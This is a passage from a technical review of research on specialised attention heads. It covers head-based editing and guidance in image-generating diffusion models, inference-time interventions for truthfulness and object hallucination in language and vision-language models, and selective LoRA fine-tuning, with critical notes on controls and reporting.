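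Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing are different problems. Tracing shows where the model carries a fact, but an edit elsewhere can override it. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where you would expect the location to matter more, but it still explained very little of how well the edits worked.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that in one model, LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98, but that this relationship depended on the model. That paper compared averages across layers, whereas the 2023 study tested whether tracing helps with individual facts, so the results don't directly conflict.

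Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with attention heads. They used a probe to select 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. Adding a simple vector to these heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful, and the same method worked much less well on random heads. But when the researchers trained the best possible edit for each set, 16 random heads often worked just as well, so the first result is weaker evidence than it seems that the selected heads are special. When they edited only one head at a time, five of 24 randomly chosen heads matched fine-tuning across all the heads.

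This is a smaller problem for Head Pursuit than for methods that train their edits. A trained edit can make a head write something new. Head Pursuit multiplies a head's output by −1 or 5, which can only reverse or enlarge what the head already writes, so random heads are less likely to produce the desired change. Whether the edited heads had a special role beforehand may not matter to someone who only wants to control a model.

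### What to report

A sound report of specialised heads needs to include:

- **The full selection rule.** This means the question, the positions read, the data and the number of heads, along with how much the list changes when the researchers use half the data or a different question.
- **Results on new examples.** Selecting and testing heads on the same examples makes the effect look larger than it is.
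- **Many random sets.** They should match the selected heads by layer and, for visual heads, by attention to the image. Nineteen is the minimum for a single test at the 0.05 level, and twelve tests need at least 239. Plotting every random set is better than giving only an average.
- **The exact intervention.** Steering and removal support different claims, so a report that makes both needs both tests. It should also give results for several strengths and set sizes, and for mean or resample ablation as well as zero.
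- **Effects on other tasks.** The model must be able to do these tasks before the intervention, and probabilities are more informative than accuracy when accuracy is near 0% or 100%.
- **A check on the selection method itself.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same method on networks with randomised weights. If it finds equally convincing "colour heads" there, a high score is not evidence of anything the model learned.
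- **A check that the questions require the image.** On one of the tests that Kadir and Sonntag built from maths diagrams, the model got 85% right with a blank grey picture and 82.5% with the real one. Masking visual heads can reveal very little on a test like that.

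## Do image-generating models have heads for visual attributes?

Several groups have reported heads for colour, texture, lighting or style in image-generating models. The methods for finding them differ from those used on text models because image generators work differently.

A diffusion transformer starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over a few dozen steps. In models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, the network takes the noisy picture $x_t$ and estimates the direction $v$ from the clean picture towards the noise. Each step moves the picture a short way in the opposite direction:

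$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Delta t\; v(x_t, t)$$

Here $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture). At every step, the patches of the picture and the words of the prompt form one sequence of tokens, so a head can carry information in either direction between the word "red" and a patch. The older Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses a mostly convolutional network, whose 128 cross-attention heads carry information only from the prompt to the picture.

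An image-generating model outputs a direction for each image patch rather than a score for each word, so it has no unembedding matrix that could translate a head's output into words. Researchers have instead studied heads by comparing their outputs under different prompts, measuring their attention to words, perturbing them and examining the resulting image, or training classifiers on their internal vectors.

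### Heads that respond to an edit

In *HeadRouter*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads in FLUX that respond to eight kinds of edit, including changes of shape, colour, texture and style. They built 500 pairs of prompts for each kind. For colour, the two prompts in a pair name different colours, and each also contains a word of another kind. A head counts as sensitive to colour if its outputs for the two prompts differ strongly. However, the published definition allows the other word to change too, so some of the difference may not come from colour.

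Removing the head most sensitive to an attribute visibly changed that attribute, and swapping the head's output between two pictures partly transferred the attribute. The main paper shows these effects only in example pictures and doesn't compare them with the effects of doing the same to random heads.

To edit a photograph, HeadRouter runs one process that reconstructs the original and another that makes the edit. It computes the cosine similarity $s_h$ between head $h$'s outputs in the two processes, then multiplies the head's output in the edit by $w_h$:

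$$\tilde d_h = \frac{s_{\max}-s_h}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}, \qquad w_h = 1 + \gamma\,\sigma\big(k(\tilde d_h-\delta)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$, $k$ and $\delta$ are constants. If three heads have similarities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55, their values of $\tilde d_h$ are 0, 0.375 and 1, so the third head gets the largest boost.

On two editing benchmarks, HeadRouter scored 0.3203 for how well the picture matched the prompt, compared with 0.3098 for RF-Inversion, the FLUX editing method it builds on. It also scored higher for similarity to the original photograph, at 0.9194 compared with 0.9029. These scores don't isolate the effect of the head weights, because HeadRouter also has a component that strengthens the prompt's influence on relevant patches. The main paper shows what happens without the head weights, but only through example images. The method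 also recalculates the weights for each edit, so it could work even if no head kept the same role from one edit to the next.

### Scoring heads against concept words

Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, gave every head in Stable Diffusion v1.4 a score for each of 34 concepts, such as colours, animals and materials. GPT-4o supplied ten words for each concept. While the model generated 2,100 pictures, the researchers repeated this procedure for every head at each of 50 steps:

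1. Draw one word at random for each concept.
2. Compute how strongly the picture would attend to each of the 34 words through this head, averaged over the picture.
3. Give the head one point for the concept whose word gets the most attention.

They then rescaled the points so that each concept's scores average 1 across the heads, which gives the concept's head relevance vector. Counting points stops heads with generally large attention scores from dominating the vector. However, a head gets a point even when a concept wins narrowly, and the score measures the head's attention to a word, not its output.

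To test the ranking, Jungwon Park and colleagues multiplied the attention weights on the prompt's words by −2, changing one more head at each step. A copper object stopped looking like copper after 11 heads when they started with those most relevant to materials, and after 71 when they started with the least relevant.

They also used CLIP to track how well the pictures matched the concept word, and measured the area between the curves for the two orders. Over six concepts, the area averaged 10.12 for the relevance ranking and 0.62 for three random orders. The relevance ranking did best for every concept, but the random orders varied widely. For materials, one random order scored 5.85 and the relevance ranking 6.63. The random orders mixed heads from all layers, so some of the advantage may come from the layers that contain the relevant heads.

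The scores can also help with ambiguous words. Stable Diffusion often draws lavender flowers when the prompt asks for "a vase in lavender color". Jungwon Park and colleagues doubled each head's colour score, subtracted its plant score, and multiplied the head's attention to "lavender" by the result. A head that scores 3 for colour and 0.5 for plants gets a factor of 5.5, while a head with those scores reversed gets −2.

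They tried this on ten prompts that the model often misinterpreted, generating ten pictures for each. According to human raters, the share of pictures showing the wrong meaning fell from 63.0% to 15.9%. However, the user has to specify the right and wrong meanings, information the unaltered model doesn't get.

The researchers also added the scores to Attend-and-Excite, an existing method for prompts whose objects tend to be left out of the picture. For prompts naming two animals, the match between picture and prompt rose from 0.3544 to 0.3702. Only the weighting of the heads changed, so the gain probably comes from that. In a third test, on image editing, the new method also changed which attention maps it copied from the original picture, so the head scores may not explain all of its gain. None of the three tests included a comparison with shuffled head scores, which would show whether it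 matters which heads get the high scores.

### Finding the animal in the picture

*Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scores to locate an object in a generated picture. An earlier method, DAAM, averages the attention to a word such as "monkey" over all 128 heads. Park, Ko and colleagues averaged it over only the 30 heads most relevant to animals, then compared the resulting map with outlines drawn by another model. For 100 pictures of ten animals, the table gives the area where the map and the outline overlap, as a share of the total area they cover. Each column uses a different threshold for deciding which parts of the attention map belong to the animal.

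| Heads averaged | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 0.7490 | 0.7540 | 0.6261 |
| 20 most relevant | 0.7436 | 0.7001 | 0.5386 |
| 30 most relevant | 0.7698 | 0.7765 | 0.6785 |
| 40 most relevant | 0.7669 | 0.7412 | 0.6315 |
| 30 least relevant | 0.6654 | 0.6172 | 0.4649 |

The most relevant heads clearly outperform the least relevant ones, but the gain over using all heads is small and depends on how many are chosen. With 20 heads, the method did worse than DAAM at every threshold. The researchers chose 30 heads using the same animal benchmark and did not test random sets of 30.

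They also show one picture in which the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. When processing the word "mouse", the heads most relevant to animals attended to the animal, and those most relevant to electronics attended to the computer mouse. Checking where these heads attend could help diagnose misread prompts, but this is a single example.

### Disturbing one head at a time

In *Fine-Grained Perturbation Guidance via Attention Head Selection* (Ahn, Kang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers amplified a head's effect by making the model worse and steering away from the result. At each step, the model makes a normal prediction and one with the chosen head disturbed, so that every token attends only to itself through that head. The final prediction exaggerates the difference:

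$$\hat\epsilon = \hat\epsilon_{\text{normal}} + w\,(\hat\epsilon_{\text{normal}} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{disturbed}})$$

If disturbing a head weakens shadows, guidance with that head should strengthen them. In Stable Diffusion 3, which has 576 heads, guidance with different single heads made pictures darker, strengthened shadows or shifted colours towards blue. Guidance with head 15 in layer 11 slanted the whole picture, and combining that head with a lighting head produced both effects.

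The evidence for these single-head effects is a set of pictures. Ahn and colleagues show some effects on several subjects, including an apple, a dog and people, and also give examples from FLUX. They don't report how many heads have a recognisable effect, but describe such effects as occasional. They also don't measure brightness or slant over a large set of prompts, whereas Basile and colleagues could count colour words in captions.

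They did measure how well selected heads improve pictures overall. Their search method, HeadHunter, works as follows:

1. Disturb each remaining head in turn, along with any heads already selected, and generate pictures for a few prompts.
2. Score the pictures, for example with PickScore, a model trained to predict human preferences.
3. Add the $k$ heads with the highest average scores to the selection.
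4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

The selection for general quality took one round, with 20 pictures per head, or 11,520 in total. Half of the 20 came from the prompt "a photo of beautiful girl", but the selected heads also worked on 1,000 varied prompts from COCO. Disturbing only the top six heads gave FID scores about as good as, or better than, disturbing all 24 heads in the best layer. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. Adding too many heads oversimplified the pictures. Whole layers are a useful baseline, but random sets of six heads would test the selection more directly.

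For particular styles, such as "cinematic lighting", the search ran five rounds and selected three heads in each. Ahn and colleagues tested the heads on 50 new subjects and compared them with classifier-free guidance, the standard technique, which exaggerates the difference between predictions with and without the prompt. All four scores come from models that predict how much people would like a picture:

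| Guidance (strength) | PickScore | Aesthetic score | HPS | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.66 | 5.37 | 0.2147 | −0.591 |
| Selected heads (3) | 20.70 | 5.92 | 0.2901 | 0.470 |
| Standard (3) | 20.87 | 5.71 | 0.2924 | 0.844 |
| Standard (3) and heads (3) | 20.92 | 5.93 | 0.3036 | 0.845 |
| Standard (6) | 20.92 | 5.80 | 0.3046 | 1.063 |

Guidance with the selected heads works much better than no guidance, so the choice of heads carries over to new subjects. Adding them to standard guidance mainly raises the aesthetic score. Doubling the strength of standard guidance does as well or better on the other three scores. None of the scores measures style alone, so the claim that the heads strengthen a chosen style rests mostly on example pictures.

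### Objects that fail to appear

Image generators often leave out something the prompt asks for. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, intervened on heads to reduce this problem. They had FLUX generate pictures of two objects. For each head, they trained a probe to predict whether an object would appear, using the key vector of that object's word. The best probe was 91.0% accurate, and the top 300 of the 1,368 probes all exceeded 80%.

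The researchers then shifted the word's key vector in those 300 heads during the early steps:

$$k_c \leftarrow k_c + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

The direction $\theta_h$ points from the average key for objects that appeared to the average key for objects that didn't. $\sigma_h$ is the typical spread along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

The probes also classify an object as missing at the start of successful pictures, before the object has formed. Kanghyun Baek and colleagues argue that shifting towards "missing" strengthens this signal, which pushes the model to draw the object. The shift might also work by making patches attend more to the word, since their attention depends on the word's key.

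On prompts with two to six objects, FLUX's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.61, compared with 0.53 for both competing methods. With six objects, it rose from 0.18 to 0.40. Changing 100 of the 576 heads in Stable Diffusion 3.5 raised its average from 0.55 to 0.64. Although the probes were trained only on objects, the same approach also raised FLUX's scores for shapes, from 0.4995 to 0.5819, and textures, from 0.6419 to 0.7039. Its score for colours barely changed.

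These comparisons show that the method works, but they don't test whether the 300 selected heads work better than 300 others. The selected heads carry information about whether an object has appeared, and aren't specific to shape or texture. They make up more than a fifth of the model's heads.

### Do the roles last across steps and prompts?

An image generator uses the same heads at every step, so a head could affect the layout early on and the texture later. To check this, Jungwon Park and colleagues calculated a relevance vector for each concept at each of the 50 steps. In a two-dimensional plot, these 1,700 vectors grouped by concept, not by step, which suggests that heads keep the same roles across steps. They also averaged the vectors over all concepts and found almost no difference between steps. This is weaker evidence because every head gets the same number of points at every step,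 so the averages would tend to look alike even if heads switched concepts.

In newer models, heads' sensitivity to a word changes over the steps, according to *What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a head can attend less to all words while still favouring colours. The architecture may also matter, because Stable Diffusion v1.4 encodes the prompt once and reuses it, whereas FLUX updates the word vectors with information from the unfinished picture. Kanghyun Baek and colleagues intervened in the early steps, although their probes were most accurate in the middle ones.

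Relevance vectors have the best evidence across prompts. For colours, animals and materials, the weakening test used words left out of the scoring, such as "teal", "rabbit" and "copper". Facial expressions were an exception. The larger Stable Diffusion XL drew them correctly, but weakening the supposedly relevant heads before the others made no meaningful difference.

Ahn and colleagues tested their style heads with an empty prompt. Some sets of heads still produced traces of their style, such as line art or cubism, while the effect of a psychedelic set became weak or ambiguous. A head's effect can also depend on which other heads are disturbed with it. Disturbing one head alone produced only blurry, reddish pictures, but disturbing it together with heads selected earlier added a warm tone.

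## Can adjusting heads while a model runs make its answers more accurate?

The methods for image generators were meant to produce pictures that people like or that match the prompt better. Factual answers can be tested more strictly because they can be right or wrong. Inverting heads can remove colour words or reduce toxic language, but neither change makes an answer more accurate. To claim a gain in accuracy, researchers have to score answers against the truth and check that the model hasn't just started giving less detail or answering "yes" more often.

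### Two methods from 2023

Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the outputs of a few heads in a direction associated with true answers. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed it on LLaMA-7B, using 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It works like this:

1. Pair each question with true and false answers, run the model on each pair, and record every head's mixed value vector at the last token.
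2. For each head, train a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones, and rank the heads by accuracy on held-out pairs. The best head reached 83.3%, where guessing would give 50%.
3. Keep the top heads, for example 48 of the model's 1,024.
4. For every token the model generates, shift each selected head's vector before the output matrix:

$$r_p^h \leftarrow r_p^h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

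The direction $\theta_h$ points from the head's average vector for false answers to its average for true ones, $\sigma_h$ is the typical spread along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". ITI raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, but Alpaca's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. In Vicuna, which is also based on LLaMA, the score rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, though the figures imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

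With the same small set of training questions, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%, putting example questions and answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5%, and doing both raised it to 51.4%. In a separate comparison, shifting the selected heads gave 42.3%, shifting all heads gave 35.4%, and shifting the selected heads in random directions gave 31.2%. These results support the choice of directions more than the choice of heads, because Wang and Veitch later found that random heads often did as well when the edits were optimised. Because the shift is the same for every input, ITI amounts to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream in each layer.

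The same directions that ITI used on TruthfulQA also raised accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 35.7% to 40.2%. But the model became worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its loss rising from 2.16 to 2.48.

The other early method, PASTA, makes selected heads attend to a part of the prompt that the user has marked. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, chose the heads by steering one at a time on 1,000 training examples from each of several tasks. They kept the heads that ranked near the top for every task, which left 25 to 86 heads in LLaMA-7B. If $G$ is the set of marked tokens, each selected head's attention weights become

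$$A'_{p,j} = \frac{A_{p,j}}{C_p}\ \text{ if } j \in G, \qquad A'_{p,j} = \frac{\alpha A_{p,j}}{C_p}\ \text{ otherwise}$$

where $C_p$ makes the weights sum to one and $\alpha$ is 0.01. If a head originally sends 10% of its attention to the marked sentence, it now sends 0.1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 92%.

LLaMA-7B averaged 67.3% over four tasks with a plain prompt and 73.5% with examples in the prompt. PASTA raised the average to 95.5%, or 85.9% when the researchers selected the heads without using the task they were testing. Without PASTA, putting asterisks around the important text lowered the average to 49.4%.

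Adjusting heads can also make a model follow an instruction more often but answer correctly less often. This happened on one of the tasks, which asked for a person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. With heads selected on other tasks, LLaMA-7B's rate of valid JSON rose from 60.0% to 88.2%, but its rate of correct occupations in JSON fell from 54.9% to 49.1%. In GPT-J, valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5% while correct answers fell from 25.1% to 18.6%, even when this task was among those used to select the heads.

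LLaMA-7B did worse on this task with all heads steered than with none steered. Qingru Zhang and colleagues recommend steering about 50 to 150 heads, because steering more eventually makes the text less fluent.

### Counting objects that aren't there

Most recent work on VLMs targets object hallucination, where the model mentions an object that isn't in the picture. The usual measure for captions is CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with a list people made of the objects in the picture. CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, and CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that are hallucinated. An object missing from the list counts as hallucinated even if it is visible.

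CHAIRs depends heavily on caption length. If each object a model mentions has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a caption with three objects has a 27% chance of containing an error, and a caption with eight has a 57% chance. A method that shortens captions will therefore lower CHAIRs even if the model identifies objects no more accurately.

### Retraining 32 heads in LLaVA

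In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) looked for the heads responsible for object hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Using captions for 200 photographs, they ranked heads by how much lower their attention to the image was around mentions of hallucinated objects than around mentions of real ones. They then removed heads one at a time and measured how the probability of the hallucinated words changed. The 32 heads with the largest effects came from 19 layers.

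They made two changes based on these heads. The first is an adapter, a small trained addition to the weights that produce the heads' queries, keys and values. They trained it to prefer human captions to the model's own hallucinated ones. The second is a controller that operates while the model runs. It computes $g_t$, the average share of attention that the 32 heads send to the image, and lowers the score of every object word $v$ when that share is below 8%:

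$$\ell_v \leftarrow \ell_v + 10\,\min(0,\; g_t - 0.08)$$

If the heads send 3% of their attention to the image, the controller lowers each object word's score by 0.5. The most it can lower a score is 0.8. The controller measures the heads' attention but doesn't change their outputs.

These are the results on 400 new photographs:

| | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 37.0% | 15.6% | 61.1 |
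| Controller only | 31.0% | 14.1% | 62.1 |
| Adapter only | 26.5% | 10.4% | 27.6 |
| Both | 23.0% | 9.6% | 29.6 |

The controller alone had a modest effect, and its reduction in CHAIRi was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from the adapter, which also more than halved the length of the captions. With both in use, the captions mentioned 70% of the real objects, down from 78%.

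Sandhu and colleagues repeated the test with limits of 64, 80 and 128 tokens. At 128, the unaltered model had a CHAIRs of 51.3% with captions averaging 84 words, while the model with both changes had a CHAIRs of 21.5% with captions averaging 44 words. It is fairer to compare the changed model with the unaltered model at the 64-token limit, where the unaltered model's captions averaged 50 words. Its CHAIRs was then 28.0%, which reduces the gap from 30 points to 6.5. The gap in CHAIRi is only 1.5 points (10.7% against 9.2%).

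With the adapter alone, CHAIRs rose from 22.3% to 26.5% and then fell back to 22.3% across the three increasing limits. The fall is odd because, if the model always picks the most probable token, a higher limit can only add words to a caption, so CHAIRs shouldn't go down. The runs may have differed in some other way.

As a control, the researchers trained the same adapter on a layer-matched random set of heads. On 200 photographs, CHAIRs was 40.0% with the random heads, no better than the unaltered model, and 10.0% with the selected ones. This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters for the adapter. However, they report only one random set, and they don't explain why the selected heads did so much better here than on the main 400 photographs. They also don't give caption lengths for the random-head adapter, so we can't rule out that the selected heads might mainly be better places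 to teach a model to write short captions.

### Truthfulness scores from the base model

In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a VLM inherits its truthful heads from the language model it is built on. For each head, they trained a probe to tell whether an answer agrees with the text or image provided. The probe's accuracy is the head's Truth Score.

When the researchers probed related models with similar data, the heads' scores correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98. Vicuna's scores on text questions correlated at 0.51 to 0.64 with its LLaVA descendants' scores on image questions. The correlation between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B was close to zero, as expected, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so head 5 in one model has no particular connection to head 5 in an unrelated one. Fine-tuning keeps the numbering and, according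 to Choi and colleagues, barely changes the heads' weights.

Their method, TruthProbe, multiplies every head's output by a gate that depends on its Truth Score $S_h$:

$$g_h = 1 + \lambda\,\mathrm{norm}(S_h)$$

For captions, the normalisation subtracts the layer's average score from each head's score. With $\lambda = 7.5$, a head whose probe is 5 percentage points more accurate than average gets a gate of 1.375, and one whose probe is 5 points below average gets 0.625. For the yes-or-no questions in POPE, the normalised scores run from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is at most 0.3, so no head is weakened.

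Using scores from the base language model, TruthProbe lowered CHAIRs from 23.0% to 17.4% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 13.4% to 11.2% in LLaVA-NeXT. The effects were weaker in newer models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, CHAIRs rose from 9.4% to 9.8%. For Qwen2.5-VL, one table in the paper shows a fall from 13.2% to 12.2%, while another, apparently for the same settings, shows a rise from 13.0% to 13.2%. The researchers limited captions to 64 tokens but didn't report their length or how many real objects they mentioned.

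On POPE, TruthProbe seems to make models more willing to say "yes". Half of the questions are about objects in the picture and half are about absent ones, so a model's published accuracy and recall (the share of present objects that it confirms) determine how often it wrongly accepts an absent object. The last column of this table shows this calculated rate. The photographs come from COCO and A-OKVQA.

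| Model | Photographs | Accuracy | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | COCO | 86.9 → 86.7% | 79.1 → 80.1% | 5.3 → 6.7% |
| | A-OKVQA | 86.3 → 85.7% | 87.8 → 90.1% | 15.2 → 18.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | COCO | 87.7 → 88.3% | 78.8 → 80.9% | 3.4 → 4.3% |
| | A-OKVQA | 87.4 → 87.7% | 86.8 → 89.7% | 12.0 → 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | COCO | 87.6 → 88.1% | 78.2 → 79.9% | 3.0 → 3.7% |
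| | A-OKVQA | 87.4 → 87.8% | 86.0 → 87.7% | 11.2 → 12.1% |

The model hallucinated objects more often in all six rows. Accuracy still rose in four of them because the model missed fewer real objects.

As a control, Choi and colleagues replaced the adjustments with random numbers between −1 and 1, which lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on COCO photographs from 86.9% to 86.1%. The comparison is unfair because the random numbers produce gates from 0 to 2, while the real gates for this model range from 1 to 1.2. Shuffling the Truth Scores among the heads in each layer would be a better control. Multiplying all heads by the average gate would show whether the differences between heads matter.

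Results on other tests varied. On GQA, which requires reasoning about pictures, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 58.0% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 60.5% to 62.4% in InternVL3-9B. A medical VLM improved from 48.8% to 55.0% on 500 questions about CT scans. When the researchers retested ITI on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, it raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA only from 56.4% to 57.6%. This was far less than the gain in Alpaca, but both the model and the judge were different.

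### Do the same heads matter for every question?

In *Intervene-All-Paths*, Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025) scored heads separately for what they take from the image and what they contribute to the wording. The wording score measures how much adding a head's output to the residual stream raises the probability of correct words compared with hallucinated ones. Their method, AllPath, then adjusts different heads depending on the type of question.

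Which heads were identified as wording heads depended strongly on the answer format. Head rankings from two sets of yes-or-no questions correlated at 0.82 to 0.84, but the correlation fell to 0.12 when the researchers turned similar questions about the same pictures into multiple-choice ones. A head that promotes hallucinations in one format may therefore do little in another.

Qian and colleagues also blocked all attention from the answer tokens to the image. Accuracy on POPE fell by only 1.2 to 1.9 points, while CHAIRi rose from 14.6% to 32.4%. For yes-or-no questions, the model apparently moves the visual information into the words of the question before it answers, which fits Kadir and Sonntag's masking results. Making heads attend more to the image while the model writes "yes" or "no" may therefore come too late to help.

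*V-ITI* (2025) adapts ITI to images and is evaluated more broadly than most, on five general benchmarks and three for hallucination. On HallusionBench, which also tests reasoning, it reports a gain of 2.14 on one accuracy measure but only 0.3 on another.

### Gains and side effects compared

The four methods with the most detailed results all selected heads on examples that they didn't use for the final test. They differ more in their controls and costs:

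| Method | Random control | Side effects | Compared with all heads or a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | Random directions in the selected heads: almost no gain | Worse prediction of web text; less informative answers in Vicuna | All heads did worse; examples in the prompt did better |
| PASTA | Single heads varied widely | Less fluent text with too many heads; sometimes fewer correct answers | All heads did worse; examples in the prompt usually did worse |
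| Sandhu and colleagues | One layer-matched set, for the adapter only: no gain | Shorter captions that mention fewer real objects | Neither |
| TruthProbe | Random gates, but much stronger than the real ones | More false "yes" answers; caption length unknown | Neither |

Neither of the two VLM papers in the table compares its method with a prompt telling the model to mention only objects it can clearly see. This comparison would be easy to run and important, given how well prompting did against ITI. Sandhu and colleagues didn't test their model on general benchmarks or train an adapter on all heads.

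Their retest of two earlier methods shows how much results depend on the setup. At each step, SPIN selects and suppresses the heads that attend least to the image. It raised CHAIRs from 28.0% to 30.3% with the 64-token limit but lowered CHAIRs from 51.3% to 47.5% with the 128-token limit. VCD, which compares the model's predictions for the real image and a noisy copy, raised CHAIRi at all three limits.

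Adjusting simpler targets than individual heads can also improve accuracy. *ONLY* (2025) intervenes in a single layer and reports that the total score on MM-Vet, a general test for VLMs, rose from 26.1 to 32.8, although the maths part of that score fell from 11.5 to 3.8.

### Why looking harder may not help

Many methods assume that models hallucinate because they attend too little to the image. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) argues that work on these methods typically doesn't measure whether attention to the image is too low, and instead treats any success as proof that it is.

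Direct evidence on whether attention predicts hallucination is mixed. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that real and hallucinated objects drew similar amounts of attention to the image in layers 20 to 27, where that attention was strongest. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) found that attention did predict hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it averaged the raw pre-softmax scores rather than the weights that determine a head's output.

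Averages over heads may also hide the useful signal. In *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026), the link between image attention and hallucination changed direction between POPE and captions. The pattern across individual heads, rather than the overall level of attention, predicted hallucination.

Even a head that attends to the right part of an image may not add the information needed for a correct answer. Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with a refrigerator but no oven. A head gives 20% of its attention to the refrigerator, but its value matrix extracts only "kitchen appliance", which raises the scores of "refrigerator" and "oven" by 0.4 each. Tripling the attention raises each score by 1.2 instead of 0.4. This doesn't help the model distinguish the two appliances, and it makes the model more likely to mention an oven. The head also has less attention left for the text, so it passes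 on less information from it.

This is why Junsung Park and colleagues' distinction between pointer and writer heads matters here. A method that boosts attention could check whether each chosen head writes different things for real and hallucinated objects, and skip the heads that don't.

Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026), in *Focus Matters*, found that tokens that receive little attention in the image encoders of VLMs still have a noticeable influence through their values. Replacing or neutralising those values reduced hallucination while largely preserving the evidence for real objects.

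Strengthening attention can also do harm. *SAVAA* (2026) reports that boosting attention to the image by a fixed factor is too weak at some steps and causes new hallucinations at others, so it adjusts the boost for each token. *HaloProbe* (2026) found that interventions inside the model often made captions repetitive or unnatural. Instead of adjusting heads, it uses a separate hallucination detector on the model's output.

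## Can head roles guide training and architecture?

Adjusting heads while a model runs leaves its weights unchanged. Researchers have also used differences between heads to make lasting changes: training only some heads, reducing computation for the rest, and choosing the attention pattern of a new image encoder.

### Training a quarter of the heads

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large model by training far fewer parameters. It freezes each original matrix and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to the original. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one head's value matrix has 3,584 × 128 = 458,752 entries. At rank 8, the two thin matrices have 3,584 × 8 and 8 × 128 entries, or 29,696 in total.

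Ordinary LoRA acts on every token and every head. Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues (2025), in *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads*, introduced Image-LoRA, which changes only the value vectors of image tokens, and only in chosen heads. For a chosen head $h$ and an image token $j$, the value vector becomes

$$v_j^h = W_V^h x_j + s\,B^h A\,x_j$$

Heads in the same layer share the thin matrix $A$, and each has its own $B^h$. The scaling factor $s$ includes $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of chosen heads in the layer, so that layers with many chosen heads don't change much more than layers with few.

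Within a layer, a text token uses an image token's key and value but never its query. On high-resolution screenshots, adapting values alone gave 37.35% accuracy, compared with 29.60% for keys alone and 34.77% for both.

The method chooses heads by how much training them would help:

1. Attach a rank-1 version of the adapter to every head, with a random, frozen $A$ and with $B^h$ set to zero. The model's output doesn't change yet.
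2. Run the training examples and compute the gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to each $B^h$. The head's score, summed over the examples, is

$$I(h) = \|\nabla_{B^h}\,\ell\|^2$$

3. Divide the budget of heads among the layers in proportion to the square root of each layer's total score. Two layers with totals of 9 and 1 get heads in a ratio of 3 to 1.
4. In each layer, shortlist twice as many top-scoring heads as it is due, then pick heads from the shortlist whose gradients differ from one another.

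A high score means a small change to the head's values would change the loss a lot, but it doesn't measure what the head does now.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 attention heads, but each group of seven shares keys and values, so there are only 112 value matrices to adapt. Luo and colleagues chose 28 of them, which meant training 629,781 parameters on average. That is about a quarter of the 2,523,192 trained in ordinary LoRA, which adapted queries and values in all heads.

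They tested both methods on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the model must point to an item in a screenshot, and on RefCOCO. They varied the number of image tokens by resizing the pictures. The last column gives the operations that each method adds per training example, in billions:

| Test | Image tokens | Before training | Ordinary LoRA | Image-LoRA | Added operations (ordinary / Image-LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
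| ScreenSpot-Pro | 4,195 | 22.38% | 37.18% | 37.35% | 76.5 / 15.9 |
| | 3,367 | 14.97% | 30.12% | 30.98% | 64.0 / 12.7 |
| | 2,534 | 8.95% | 25.30% | 24.44% | 51.4 / 10.0 |
| | 1,677 | 9.12% | 20.48% | 18.24% | 38.4 / 6.6 |
| RefCOCO | 851 | 90.80% | 93.40% | 93.60% | 25.9 / 3.4 |
| | 426 | 83.00% | 93.20% | 93.00% | 19.4 / 1.6 |

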